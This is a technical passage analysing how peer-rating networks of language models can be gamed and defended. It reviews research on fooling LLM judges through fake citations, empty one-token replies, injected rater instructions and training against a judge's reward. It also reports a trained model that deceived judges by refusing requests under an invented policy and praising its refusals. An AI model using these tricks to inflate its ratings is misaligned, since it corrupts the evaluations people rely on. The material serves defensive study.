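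Suppose that in Fortytwo's test group, the errors of copies of the same model have a correlation of 0.6. The 17 copies of gpt-oss-120b are then equivalent to about 1.6 independent raters, the 12 copies of GLM-4.5 to about 1.6, and the 7 copies of Qwen3 235B to about 1.5. The whole group of 36 would be equivalent to about 4.3 independent raters if different models made unrelated errors, but only about 2.1 if the correlation between different models were 0.39, as in Kohli's panel.

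Giving each of the three models the same total weight would hardly change the last figure, because most of the loss would now come from errors that different models share. But it would make the group safer, because when all 36 votes count equally, the 17 copies need only two more votes for a majority if they agree on a wrong answer. These figures are rough, because the formula describes averages, whereas Fortytwo ranks answers from pairwise comparisons. The true correlations could also be higher or lower, especially since Larin and colleagues varied the randomness of the answers.

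An operator can use questions with known answers to measure the correlations, and then reduce the combined weight of models that fail together. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check that needs no answer key. They show raters two claims that cannot both be true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". Two raters who accept both claims have certainly made the same mistake. The check caught between 30 and 78 per cent of the shared errors in the models' stated verdicts. It missed cases where both raters accepted the false claim and rejected the true one.

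These measurements would help the operator of a closed panel choose raters whose mistakes differ. But in an open network, an attacker who knew about the measurements could have its copies make different mistakes on the test questions and then vote together on the question it wants to influence.

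## Answers written to win ratings without being better

When raters share weaknesses, a candidate can write its answers to exploit them. A language model reads the answer it is rating, so the wording can influence the score. File-sharing networks hardly had this problem, because nothing in a damaged song could make a listener think it sounded fine. A candidate that exploits the raters' weaknesses raises *p*, the share of trust that honest raters give to attackers, without giving a false rating or creating a second identity.

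In the earlier example with one Sybil, an attacker of strength 0.5 received 14 per cent of the trust given by three honest models of strength 1. If clever wording makes its answers win two out of three comparisons instead of one out of three, its strength rises to 2 and its share to 40 per cent. If they win nine out of ten, its strength is 9 and its share 75 per cent. If the attacker rates answers the same way everyone else does, its voting weight equals its share. Limits on how far trust can spread don't help, because the honest raters give this trust directly.

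Researchers have mostly tested single judges and fixed panels, not models that set each other's weights. Their results show how much an attacker can raise an answer's score, but not how much voting weight the attacker would gain over many rounds.

### Length, formatting and tone

Padding an answer is the mildest method, and it works less well than it used to. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how much 21 judges favoured longer answers on one set of conversation tasks. The effect was below 0.011 for every judge, about a tenth of what studies of models from 2023 had found. However, the test used only one set of rating instructions.

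Judges also differ in whether they prefer longer or shorter answers. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), Llama and two other judges favoured expanded answers, Claude favoured the shorter versions, and GPT-4o had almost no preference. When the shorter answer was incomplete, every judge chose the longer one at least 88 per cent of the time.

Elaborate presentation has a larger effect. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested current judges on pairs of right and wrong answers in different styles. Conventional language-model judges lost 8.7 to 19.2 points of accuracy when the wrong answer was more elaborate.

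Subramanian also tested changes that didn't affect an answer's substance. Fake citations changed about 30 per cent of verdicts, even for Claude Opus 5.5 with extended reasoning. This figure counts every changed verdict, so it doesn't show how often a citation made a worse answer win. Rewriting the better answer in an angry, fearful or sad tone changed between 58 and 91 per cent of verdicts. An attacker can't rewrite a rival's answer, but an honest model might lose votes for writing emotionally about a tenant's eviction.

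Plain self-praise rarely works. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues had GPT-4 compare real answers with fixed replies that described themselves as accurate but didn't address the question. The fixed replies won less than 1 per cent of the time.

### Training a model to please a judge

A developer can train a model to earn high scores from a judge without knowing which answers the judge scores highly, by using the judge's scores as the training reward. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied what models learn this way. They used gpt-oss-120b's scores as the standard and trained small Qwen3 judges to imitate those scores, which ran from 0 to 9. They then trained other models to earn high scores from the small judges.

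Small judges that gave a score without reasoning first were easy to exploit. Most of the trained models eventually got full marks from these judges, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. When the small judges had also learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, the models' scores from gpt-oss-120b rose as well.

Liu and colleagues read about 100 outputs of one of these models, based on Llama 3.1 8B, and found that it had learned to deceive. It consistently refused the user's request, invented a policy that forbade it, and added an assessment that praised the refusal.

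The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. On creative-writing tasks, GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's outputs to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 per cent of the time, which put this small model ahead of several much stronger ones. The small model scored only 39 per cent on harder general tasks. Another model, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 91 per cent on creative writing and 86 per cent on the harder tasks.

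The attack worked less well on the benchmark with models that started from Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B. It also failed to fool gpt-oss-120b when the small judges were trained without that model's reasoning. An attacker may therefore need to see how the target judge reasons, which is easy when the judge is a model that anyone can run.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes a similar result by Zhou, who trained Qwen3 models on school mathematics using judges without an answer key. The judges accepted more and more answers while accuracy stayed flat, and the errors carried over to judges from other model families.

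### Replies with no content

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a cruder weakness when one of their training runs collapsed. The model had stopped solving problems and wrote only short phrases that would normally introduce a solution, but its judge, Qwen2.5 72B, kept marking them correct.

Zhao and colleagues then tested ten such replies, including a blank space and single punctuation marks, on questions from five datasets. The judges had the correct answer and only had to check whether the reply matched it.

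| Judge | Average share accepted | Highest share for one reply on one dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

The judges in the table came from different companies, and all of them accepted some empty replies, though at widely varying rates. Larger models were not necessarily more resistant, since Qwen2.5 72B accepted empty replies far more often than the 7B version.

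Some newer judges are much harder to fool in this way. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested 14 kinds of empty or manipulative reply on 471 mathematics problems. Qwen3.8 27B accepted none of them more than 1.5 per cent of the time. Qwen3.6 35B accepted one single-symbol reply 84.7 per cent of the time, but none of the others more than 3.2 per cent of the time.

A model in training will exploit a weakness in its judge only if it happens to write a reply that uses the weakness and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues predict which weakness a model will exploit first by multiplying how often the model writes such a reply by how often the judge accepts it. In their training runs, a model wrote 256 answers at each step, so an empty reply that made up 2 per cent of answers and was accepted 60 per cent of the time would earn about three rewards per step. In all 12 main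 runs where a model learned to exploit the judge, it first exploited the reply with the highest product.

The researchers had to plant the replies in earlier training data to see this happen, because the original model almost never wrote them. Only 19 of its 174,760 responses fell into any of the 14 kinds. An honest developer with a similar model is therefore unlikely to train this behavior into it by accident, but an attacker can submit the replies with a short script.

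Empty replies probably matter most where raters score each answer on its own. Fortytwo's raters see two answers side by side, and an empty reply would look much worse than a full page of tenancy advice.

### Instructions aimed at the rater

A reply can also contain instructions to the rater on what to decide. Zheng and colleagues tried this after their self-praising replies failed. They wrote a fixed reply that imitated the layout of the judge's rating form, so that GPT-4 mistook the reply for the form. It won 76.8 per cent of comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, after adjusting for length. An automated search for a better opening raised the figure to 86.5 per cent, although the reply still didn't answer any question.

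The first version rarely worked on other judges, winning 2.9 per cent of comparisons with Llama 3 8B as the judge and 0.4 per cent with Llama 3 70B. But when Zheng and colleagues repeated the automated search against each Llama judge, the reply won about 95 per cent of the time. So a reply that fails against a new judge can be a starting point for one that works.

The best current judges resist simple instructions placed in an answer well. Subramanian added a note to the wrong answer in each pair, saying that the answer had been verified and should win. All the judges were told to ignore claims about grading. The table shows how often the note reversed a correct verdict, next to each judge's normal accuracy on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons.

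| Judge | Normal accuracy | Correct verdicts reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 94.7% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 93.1% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 84.4% | 2.3% |
| Jev 1.14 | 82.3% | 23.3% |
| Mercury-Decide | 79.7% | 49.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 70.1% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 65.6% | 77.3% |

Haiku became more accurate when the note was present, probably because it treated the note as evidence that the answer was wrong. Jev and Mercury-Decide are decision models, cheap judges that give a probability for each option without writing text. Of the 14 decision models in the study, five resisted the note about as well as the large judges, and the other nine reversed between 17 and 49 per cent of their correct verdicts.

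A model's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to how well it resists this kind of manipulation. Mercury-Decide judged ordinary answers about as well as GPT-5.6 without reasoning, but the note reversed nearly half of Mercury-Decide's correct verdicts. A network that set voting weights by accuracy on ordinary answers would give Mercury-Decide more influence than Haiku, which is much harder to manipulate.

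The low figures for the large judges come from one fixed note that nobody had adapted to them. The experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that an attacker who can practise on a judge may do better. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that a judge's resistance varied substantially with the wording of its rating instructions, and that a commercial judging service from Alibaba was also vulnerable.

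### What Fortytwo's injection figure measures

Fortytwo's test of "prompt injection" provides no evidence about answers written to win ratings. Larin and colleagues put an irrelevant remark into the questions, and no answer contained anything meant to influence the raters. Fortytwo lost 0.12 points in the test, which is about one answer in 990 if each of the five repetitions covered all 198 questions.

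Larin and colleagues argue that injected instructions would have to influence a majority of independent nodes at the same time. But Liu and colleagues trained a model that deceived gpt-oss-120b, and Fortytwo's test group includes 17 copies of gpt-oss-120b, two votes short of a majority. Fortytwo's raters use different instructions and compare answers in pairs, so the same deception might not work on them. Larin and colleagues could test this by having some nodes submit wrong answers written to please the raters and counting how often those answers win.

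### When a mixed panel helps

A mixed panel protects well if its members have different weaknesses. In Lyu and colleagues' test, Qwen3.6 35B accepted the single-symbol reply on 84.7 per cent of problems, Qwen3.8 27B never accepted it, and xVerify, a small specialised judge, accepted each test reply on at most 0.4 per cent. A majority vote of these three judges would therefore accept the symbol at most 0.4 per cent of the time. Averaging the judges' scores would also partly cancel out opposite preferences about length.

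Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that a mixed panel of judges rejected many of the gains a model had made when trained with a weak judge. They trained a model to answer medical and science questions, with GPT-4o mini checking each answer against a list of criteria. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the same answers. Early in training, all three panel members rejected 39 per cent of the medical criteria that GPT-4o mini had newly marked as met. By the end they rejected 65 per cent. With gpt-oss-120b as the training judge, the figure stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

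But the model in that experiment never trained against the panel. An attacker who knows which models are on the panel can test tricks on all of them and keep only those that work on most. Fake citations would be a natural first trick to try, since they changed roughly 30 per cent of verdicts for every conventional judge that Subramanian tested.

Adding judges does not remove a weakness they all share, because averaging reduces only the errors that differ from judge to judge. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that the scores alone cannot reveal shared errors either. If every judge overrates a confident answer by 2 points, the scores are the same as if the answer were 2 points better, and the judges may agree closely in both cases. Distinguishing the two cases requires information from outside the panel, such as a known correct answer.

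An attacker can exploit the error that remains after averaging by writing many drafts and submitting the one with the highest average score. Afrin and Shihab show that the expected overrating from this search, apart from any fixed error on the question, is at most √(2*v* log *K*), where *v* limits the variance of the average error and *K* is the number of drafts. If *v* is 1, the limit is about 2.1 points for 10 drafts and 3.7 for 1,000. Each extra draft raises this limit by less than the one before. The result assumes that large errors are as rare as in a bell curve, which is not true if the attacker has a trick that reliably fools the judges.

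On 5.1 per cent of the questions in Kohli's test, all nine judges were wrong. On such questions, an attacker could submit the false answer without any trick and expect most raters to accept it.

### Written reasons and fixed criteria

Asking raters to explain their verdicts improved Fortytwo's accuracy on ordinary answers, but it does not reliably prevent manipulation. When Zhao and colleagues had judges reason step by step and took the majority of five verdicts, the share of empty replies accepted fell from 66.8 to 50.9 per cent for Qwen2.5 72B but rose from 12.6 to 40.4 per cent for Qwen2.5 7B.

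With fixed criteria, the rater answers several narrow questions instead of one general one. In Subramanian's tests, these checklists made the note to the judge less effective against eight of the nine vulnerable decision models. But they made one of the most robust models easier to fool with a fake system message, raising the success rate from 5.1 to 21.7 per cent.

Raters may also apply the criteria too loosely. Mahmoud and colleagues found three common errors, which occurred in similar proportions with weak and strong judges:

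- The judge accepts an answer that meets only part of a criterion. For example, the criterion asks for a deadline and the penalty for missing it, but the answer gives only the deadline.
- The judge treats something the answer merely implies as if the answer had stated it.
- The judge accepts a passage on the right topic that does not make the required point.

A judge that correctly applies every criterion on a list can still reward a worse answer, because the list may leave out something that matters. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, judges given the list preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Liu and colleagues gave non-reasoning judges criteria written by gpt-oss-120b, but the models trained with those judges still learned to exploit them.

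### Checking answers and removing instructions

Checks that do not depend on the rater's impression are harder to influence. Subramanian had GPT-5.6 write one reference answer per question and asked the decision models whether each response agreed with it. With the reference, 11 of the 14 models scored 90 to 93 per cent on JudgeBench, up from 69 to 85 per cent. For the two models with published results, the reference also removed the advantage that responses gained from elaborate presentation.

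This method makes GPT-5.6 a trusted rater, and any mistake in its reference answer affects every verdict. The method also needs questions with one right answer. On tasks that test precise instruction-following, one small decision model was right 28 per cent of the time with a reference and 50 per cent with a checklist. A judge may also not use the reference it is given, since the judges that accepted empty replies in Zhao and colleagues' tests had one.

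Zhao and colleagues found that judges accepted fewer empty replies when they weren't shown the question. Qwen2.5 72B's acceptance rate fell from 87.6 per cent to zero on school mathematics, but only from 62.3 to 50.1 per cent on general reasoning questions. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes judges that solve the question themselves instead of evaluating the response, which may be why hiding the question works. But a judge that can't see the question needs a reference answer, which peer raters usually lack.

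A program that compares answers by fixed rules cannot be persuaded, but it rejects many correct answers that are written in a form it does not expect. Zhao and colleagues report that one such program was right 67 per cent of the time on a test where o1 reached 96 per cent. When code is checked by running it, flattering comments likewise do not affect whether it passes, but the tests miss a wrong boundary value if none of them covers it.

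Zhao and colleagues also retrained judges on 20,000 solutions that were cut off after the first sentence and marked as wrong. The smaller of the two retrained judges accepted only 0.1 per cent of the empty replies. The operator of a closed panel could retrain openly available models in the same way, but an open network cannot retrain models that belong to other people.

Removing instructions before the vote stops only the attacks that contain recognisable instructions. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that filters can find commands by their typical wording, but that detecting attacks made through an answer's content requires comparing several models' verdicts. Zheng and colleagues tried a filter that flags unusual text, but it missed the fixed reply that had won 76.8 per cent of comparisons. Liu and colleagues rewrote their judge's instructions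 several times to warn against the deception they had found, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

Blocking one trick can also lead a model to another. When Lyu and colleagues made the judge reject the reply that a model had learned to exploit, the model exploited a different one instead, starting only 10 or 20 training steps later than it had with the first. A filter may also damage honest answers, such as a draft letter telling a landlord to disregard an earlier notice, because they can contain the kind of wording it is designed to catch.

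## Rewarding honest ratings: self-exclusion, separate groups and spot checks

A designer can also change what a rater gains from a false score. Some rules stop a rater's scores from affecting its own chance of winning, which works only while each owner has one account. Others reward raters whose scores match those of other raters or of a trusted judge, but this can reward copies of one model for making the same mistakes. Checks against ground truth avoid both problems, but they deter an attacker only if its account is worth more to it than what it would gain by lying.

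### Why barring self-ratings is not enough

Suppose models A, B and C answer the tenancy question and score each other's answers from 0 to 10, but not their own. B and C each give A a 7. B's answer deserves an 8 from both A and C, so it should win. If A gives it a 2 instead, B's average falls to 5 and A wins.

A's owner can also use a second account to rate A's answer. If that account gives A a 10 and B a 2, A's average rises to 8 and B's falls to 6, even though A scores honestly. Larin and colleagues ban self-judging in Fortytwo, but the ban prevents neither trick.

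The US National Science Foundation faced the same problem when it had grant applicants review each other's proposals in a pilot scheme. It gave bonus points to applicants whose rankings agreed with the consensus. In *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment*, Aziz, Lev and colleagues (2016) object that the bonus encourages reviewers to guess what the others think, as such rewards generally do. Without the bonus, however, applicants could improve their own chances by marking rivals down.

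### Keeping a rater's scores away from its own weight

Under a rule from economics that Aziz and colleagues call "dividing a dollar", each participant divides a fixed sum among the others and receives whatever they give it. Nothing a participant reports can change its own share.

A single pass over the trust matrix, starting from equal weights, works the same way if models may not rate themselves. In the earlier three-model example, A's weight after one pass was 0.47, which came entirely from B's and C's ratings. Repeated passes remove this protection, because A's ratings change the weights of the models that rate A. A's final weight was 0.422 with honest ratings, but it rises to 0.434 if A gives all its trust to B, which rates A more highly than C does. Carrying weights over from one question to the next also lets A influence its own weight through the models that rate it.

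Even after a single pass, A can lower B's score and so change which answer wins. Preventing that requires a different way to pick the winner.

### Impartial selection

A selection rule is *impartial* if no participant's ratings can affect its own chance of selection. *Sum of Us* (Alon, Fischer and colleagues, 2009) studies such rules for groups whose members can each approve of any number of the others. It assumes that each member cares only about its own selection.

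An impartial rule without randomness can give absurd results. Suppose two models approve of each other and the rule picks the first. If the second withdraws its approval, impartiality means that its own chance of winning cannot change, so the first still wins even though the second now has the only approval. Alon and colleagues prove that every impartial rule without randomness can fail this badly, even one that selects everybody except one member.

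Their solution is to divide the group at random. To pick one winner using two groups, the system takes these steps:

1. It tosses a coin for each model to decide which group the model joins.
2. It discards all ratings between members of the same group.
3. It tosses another coin to decide which group the winner will come from.
4. It picks the member of that group with the most approvals from the other group.

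A model's ratings now affect only the other group, so they cannot help the model win. However, the winner can be less popular than it would be otherwise. Alon and colleagues guarantee only that it will have, on average, at least a quarter as many approvals as the most popular model. In the worst case, only one model has any approvals, and it has just one. That model wins only if the coin toss selects its group and its supporter is in the other group, which happens about a quarter of the time. A model that everyone approves of wins about half the time.

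When a system selects a single winner, no impartial rule can guarantee more than half of the best total. The loss shrinks when the system selects many winners and uses more groups, so the method works better for choosing 20 raters for a panel than for choosing one answer for a user.

Dividing the places equally between groups can exclude strong candidates if most of them land in one group. Aziz and colleagues fix this with a rule called ExactDollarPartition. Each participant divides one point among several members of other groups, and each group receives places in proportion to the points its members collect. The highest-scoring members of each group then fill its places. Because the entire point goes to other groups, a participant cannot use it to win extra places for its own.

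In one example from Aziz and colleagues, eight participants in four pairs compete for five places. The pairs earn 1.22, 1.22, 1.02 and 1.55 places. The rule rounds these numbers at random so that each pair gets, on average, the number it earned. The most likely result is two places for the last pair and one for each of the others. In simulations, their rule selected good participants more often than the other strategyproof rules they tested (rules under which nobody gains by misreporting).

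### Sybils in separate groups

Random groups do little against an owner with several accounts. If the system places five Sybils in two groups at random, all five land in the same group only 1 time in 16. Otherwise, at least one can support another in the other group. With four groups, all five land together only 1 time in 256.

With two groups, the system discards about half of the Sybils' ratings of each other. It also discards about half of the honest ratings, so the Sybils' share of the remaining ratings stays roughly the same.

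A cleverer way of forming the groups would not solve this. Alon and colleagues prove that if a rule prevents even pairs of participants from gaining together, its guarantee is hardly better than that of picking winners at random. Suppose nobody approves of anybody. With *n* participants and one winner, at least two participants each have a chance of at most 1/(*n* − 1). If these two approve of each other, the rule must not improve both their chances, so one of them still has at most 1/(*n* − 1). Its own approvals cannot affect its chance, so the same limit holds if it withdraws its approval of the other. It is then the only participant with any approval, but in a group of 36 its chance of winning is at most 1 in 35.

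In a closed panel, the operator can put all versions of one developer's model in the same group, so that their ratings of each other never count. Fortytwo's test group would split into groups of 17, 12 and 7, one for each underlying model. This would stop both deliberate favours between copies and unintended favouritism, but not mistakes shared across different models. The operator would also lose the quality guarantee, which depends on random groups, because most of a good answer's supporters might be related models whose ratings would not count. An open network cannot group accounts by owner.

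Impartiality also protects only against raters that lie to improve their own chances of winning. A rater can still lie about the other group's answers in exchange for payment or to get a particular falsehood to the user.

### Paying for informative ratings

If a rater's scores cannot affect its own result, it has no selfish reason to lie, but it also has no reason to read the answers. *Peer prediction* tries to give it a reason by rewarding it when its report helps to predict what other raters will report. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced the method in 2005. According to *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020), it was the first method in which a rater does best by being honest when its peers are honest, without anyone verifying the reports.

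The designer has to know beforehand how raters' opinions are correlated. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) uses the following probabilities, which could describe two raters judging whether an answer is good or bad.

| | Second rater thinks it good | Second rater thinks it bad |
|---|---|---|
| First rater thinks it good | 40% | 15% |
| First rater thinks it bad | 15% | 30% |

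If one rater judges an answer good, the chance that the other agrees is 40 / 55, or 73 per cent. If it judges the answer bad, the chance that the other judges it good is 15 / 45, or 33 per cent. The system converts each report into the matching forecast of the other rater's report and pays the rater according to the forecast's accuracy, for example 1 minus the square of its error. If the other rater is honest, a rater that judges the answer good has an expected payment of 0.80 for reporting honestly and 0.65 for lying. For a rater that judges it bad, the expected payments are 0.78 and 0.62.

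However, if both raters call every answer good without reading it, each forecast of 73 per cent comes true and each rater earns 0.93, while honest raters average 0.79. Neither would gain by being the only one to switch to honest rating, so the arrangement is stable.

*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes two ways to avoid needing the table in advance. Raters can report how they expect others to respond, or each rater can judge many tasks so that the system can compare the reports.

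### Correlated agreement

When raters judge many tasks, the system can also avoid rewarding uninformative agreement. Under a method by Dasgupta and Ghosh, two raters earn a point if they agree about the same answer. The system then compares one rater's report on one answer with the other rater's report on a different answer, and subtracts a point if they match. With the probabilities above, honest raters agree about the same answer 70 per cent of the time and match on different answers 50.5 per cent of the time, so they earn 0.195 points on average. Raters who always say "good" earn nothing because they gain a point and lose a point every time.

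The simple method works with two possible grades but often fails with more. On a scale from 1 to 5, if one rater gives an essay 1, another is more likely than usual to give it 2. Both could gain by agreeing to report 1 whenever they think an essay deserves 1 or 2. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 grades that students on online courses gave each other on 104 questions. The method was safe for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more.

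Their own method, *correlated agreement*, removes the reason to merge grades. The designer counts two grades as agreeing if they occur together more often than they would by chance. If 1 and 2 tend to occur together, a report of 1 already matches a report of 2. Shnayder and colleagues prove that no combination of strategies earns a higher average reward than honesty, and that raters who ignore the answers earn less. Other strategies may still tie with honesty. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) gives a condition for honesty to be strictly best, which is that no two grades have the same pattern of positive and negative correlations. The designer needs to know only whether each correlation is positive or negative, and can estimate this from reports on many tasks.

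The proof assumes that raters care only about the payment. Shnayder and colleagues explicitly exclude a reviewer who misreports a restaurant's quality to send it more customers. An attacker in a voting system is like that reviewer, because it may be willing to lose a few cents in rating fees to get a false answer chosen.

### Agreeing without reading the answers

Raters can defeat correlated agreement by all basing their ratings on a feature that varies from answer to answer but takes no effort to notice. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) gives the example of students who grade essays by length, formatting or grammatical mistakes.

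Suppose half of all answers contain headings, and raters call exactly those answers good. They always agree about the same answer and match on different answers half the time, so they earn 0.5 points. Careful raters earn 0.195 and have to put effort into reading. Gao and colleagues prove that if a payment rule uses only the raters' reports, and the designer does not know the statistics of their opinions beforehand, there are always situations in which every rater does better by coordinating on an easily checked feature than by reporting honestly.

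Sybils can do this without communicating during the round. Their owner could have each account rate an answer good if it contains an even number of words. Their ratings would be so consistent that the payment rule would treat them as excellent raters.

### Peer prediction with language models

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen apply peer prediction to the answers themselves rather than to ratings of them. A separate language model, which they call the expert, reads the question and estimates how likely another participant's answer is, word for word. It then repeats the estimate after reading the answer they want to score. The score is the increase:

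score = log P(other answer | this answer) − log P(other answer)

The system averages this over the other participants. An answer that makes another answer ten times as likely scores 2.3. Qiu and colleagues argue that an informed participant can help predict an uninformed one more easily than the reverse, because someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong.

The researchers tested the method on 37,079 questions from 85 subjects. In one experiment, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy, and then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The second round of training restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters and never saw the correct answers. It also worked better than training on ratings from a 7-billion-parameter judge.

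Qiu and colleagues also compared honest and deceptive copies of the same model. Ordinary judging became worse than guessing when the participants were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, but peer prediction still worked when they were more than 100 times the expert's size. They argue that a weak expert cannot solve the question on its own, so it relies more on the answer it reads, which widens the gap between helpful and misleading answers.

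Across the tabulated pairs of models, the honest copy scored higher than the deceptive one on between 44 and 81 per cent of questions. Model size did not explain all the variation, since the best result came from an expert larger than the participants.

A separate test measured the correlation between the scores and whether individual answers were correct. It was 0.19 with a half-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter expert, so with the larger expert wrong answers tended to score higher. A 7-billion-parameter model used as an ordinary judge reached 0.24, so a designer who has a good judge may do better to use it directly.

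The correlation between scores and accuracy also varied by subject. When Qiu and colleagues averaged both over whole subjects, it was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. This is discouraging for questions such as the tenancy dispute, which require knowledge of particular rules.

### When half the participants deceive

Qiu and colleagues' proof covers one participant deceiving alone, and they describe collusion as an unsolved problem. They also tested groups of four copies of Llama 3.1 8B in which one, two or three were instructed to deceive. With Mistral 7B as the expert, a single deceiver scored lower than the honest copies, but two or three deceivers scored higher. With a much smaller expert, SmolLM 360M, the honest copies still scored higher with two deceivers in the group, and results were mixed with three.

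The deceivers in that test did not coordinate. A Sybil owner could submit one false answer in five wordings, and each version would make the others far easier to predict.

Copies of one model can have the same advantage even when they rate honestly. Suppose two copies always give the same verdict and call 55 per cent of answers good. Under the two-grade payment described above, their verdicts on the same answer always match, and their verdicts on different answers match 50.5 per cent of the time, so they earn the difference, 0.495 points. Two independent raters with the probabilities in the table earn 0.195. The copies earn about two and a half times as much because they make the same mistakes.

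This could hurt the best participant when a law changes. If most models learned an old notice period for tenants and one knows the new period, the old answer predicts the majority's answers well and the new one does not. By Qiu and colleagues' argument, an expert might infer the common mistake from a long answer that mentions the recent change. A short correct answer would not contain that clue.

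Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty remains nearly the best strategy among participants with different beliefs if the group is large and its members' beliefs are independent draws from one population. Adding copies of a model makes the group larger, but the copies' beliefs aren't independent. Even models from different companies don't fully meet this condition, because they share many mistakes.

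### How often to check

A *spot check* compares a rater's score with a trusted judgement of the same answer. The judge might be a teaching assistant for student essays or a housing lawyer for tenancy advice. Gao and colleagues study a simple scheme in which the system checks each rating with probability *c*, pays checked ratings according to their agreement with the trusted judgement, and pays a flat fee for the rest. A rater does best to work carefully if

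*c* × (extra pay that a careful rating earns when checked) ≥ cost of the extra care

If careful work costs 1 cent more than guessing and earns 10 cents more when checked, the system must check at least 10 per cent of ratings. If careful work earns a dollar more when checked, checking 1 per cent is enough.

The advantage of this scheme is that a rater's pay does not depend on what other raters report, so Sybils gain nothing by agreeing with each other, and copies with the same blind spot all lose money when a check exposes it. Gao and colleagues used such a system over three years to grade student work in a large class and say that it worked well.

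The trusted judge can check everyone who rated an answer by judging that answer once. Gao and colleagues describe a scheme by de Alfaro and colleagues that saves more effort by arranging students in layers. Trusted graders check only the top layer, and each layer below is rewarded for agreeing with the one above. If all the layers consisted of related models, however, an error that the trusted graders missed in the top layer could pass all the way down.

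### Whether peer prediction reduces the need for checks

Gao and colleagues argue that paying for unchecked ratings by peer prediction is worse than paying a flat fee, even though the reports contain some information. A flat fee pays careful and lazy raters the same, while peer prediction may pay lazy raters more if they coordinate on a feature that is easy to observe. The spot checks must then make up for that extra pay as well as the effort of rating carefully.

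In the example with headings, suppose each point in correlated agreement is worth 10 cents. On unchecked answers, raters who look only at headings earn 5 cents and careful raters earn about 2. For careful work to pay everyone better than looking at headings, the system must now check at least 31 per cent of ratings instead of 10. Gao and colleagues prove that peer prediction never lowers the required rate of checking if, without any checks, coordinating on the easily judged feature would pay better than honest rating even when honest rating took no effort. Under some natural assumptions, this condition held for every method they knew of that does not need the raters' statistics beforehand.

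Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, reply that the result depends on restrictive assumptions. Gao and colleagues fix the size of the payments, although a designer could raise them and check less often. They also add up payments task by task, whereas a tournament that pays raters by rank can motivate effort more cheaply. They assume, too, that lazy raters all notice the same feature. Xu and colleagues also point out that the theorem's starting condition already makes peer prediction equivalent to zero spot checks.

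To measure how well peer prediction motivates raters without that condition, they simulated 50 raters, each judging 50 of 500 tasks, with five raters per task. They then calculated the rate of spot checks that would motivate the raters equally well. When raters made a moderately high effort, correlated agreement was equivalent to checking slightly under half of all tasks, and two simpler agreement rules were equivalent to checking more than 60 per cent. When all raters made little effort, peer prediction was equivalent to a far lower rate of checks, because the other raters' reports were too noisy to compare against.

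The reply is convincing for human workers who make independent mistakes and don't plan to cheat. In the simulation, raters chose only how hard to work and then honestly reported what they saw, and their errors were independent. Raters that run the same model are closer to what Gao and colleagues assumed, because the same easily noticed features may sway all of them alike. Xu and colleagues accept that such features could support a very strong criticism of peer prediction, and give the example of people who judge a chatbot's answers by how authoritative they sound.

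Tournaments would also create a new use for Sybils. Xu and colleagues' version rewards each rater according to how many others it beats, so an owner could enter accounts that rate badly on purpose for its main account to beat.

### How large a penalty can be

If punishment were severe, the system would need very few spot checks. Xu and colleagues note that severe punishment is rarely possible, because in most real applications the system cannot take money from a rater. It can at most confiscate the rater's deposit and close the account, so the penalty cannot exceed what the account is worth to its owner, including future earnings.

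If a lie pays off before anyone checks it, an attacker loses by lying only if

*c* × value of the account > gain from the lie

In the earlier example of a $200 bribe, the node's account was worth $150, or $650 with a deposit. To deter the owner, the system must check about 31 per cent of ratings afterwards if there is a deposit, but even checking every rating would not be enough without one.

Checking before the vote takes effect works better, because a liar who is caught then gains nothing from the lie. The required rate of checking falls to about 24 per cent for the $650 account and to 57 per cent for the $150 account. For a new account that cost only $5 to enter and has no record to lose, it is still 98 per cent, so the trusted judge has to check nearly every rating.

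The owner of a group of Sybils does not need to risk much money. If 35 accounts cost $175 to enter and all lie about the same answer, a single check exposes them all, but the owner loses only $175. If the check came after the vote, a $200 bribe would still leave the owner $25 ahead.

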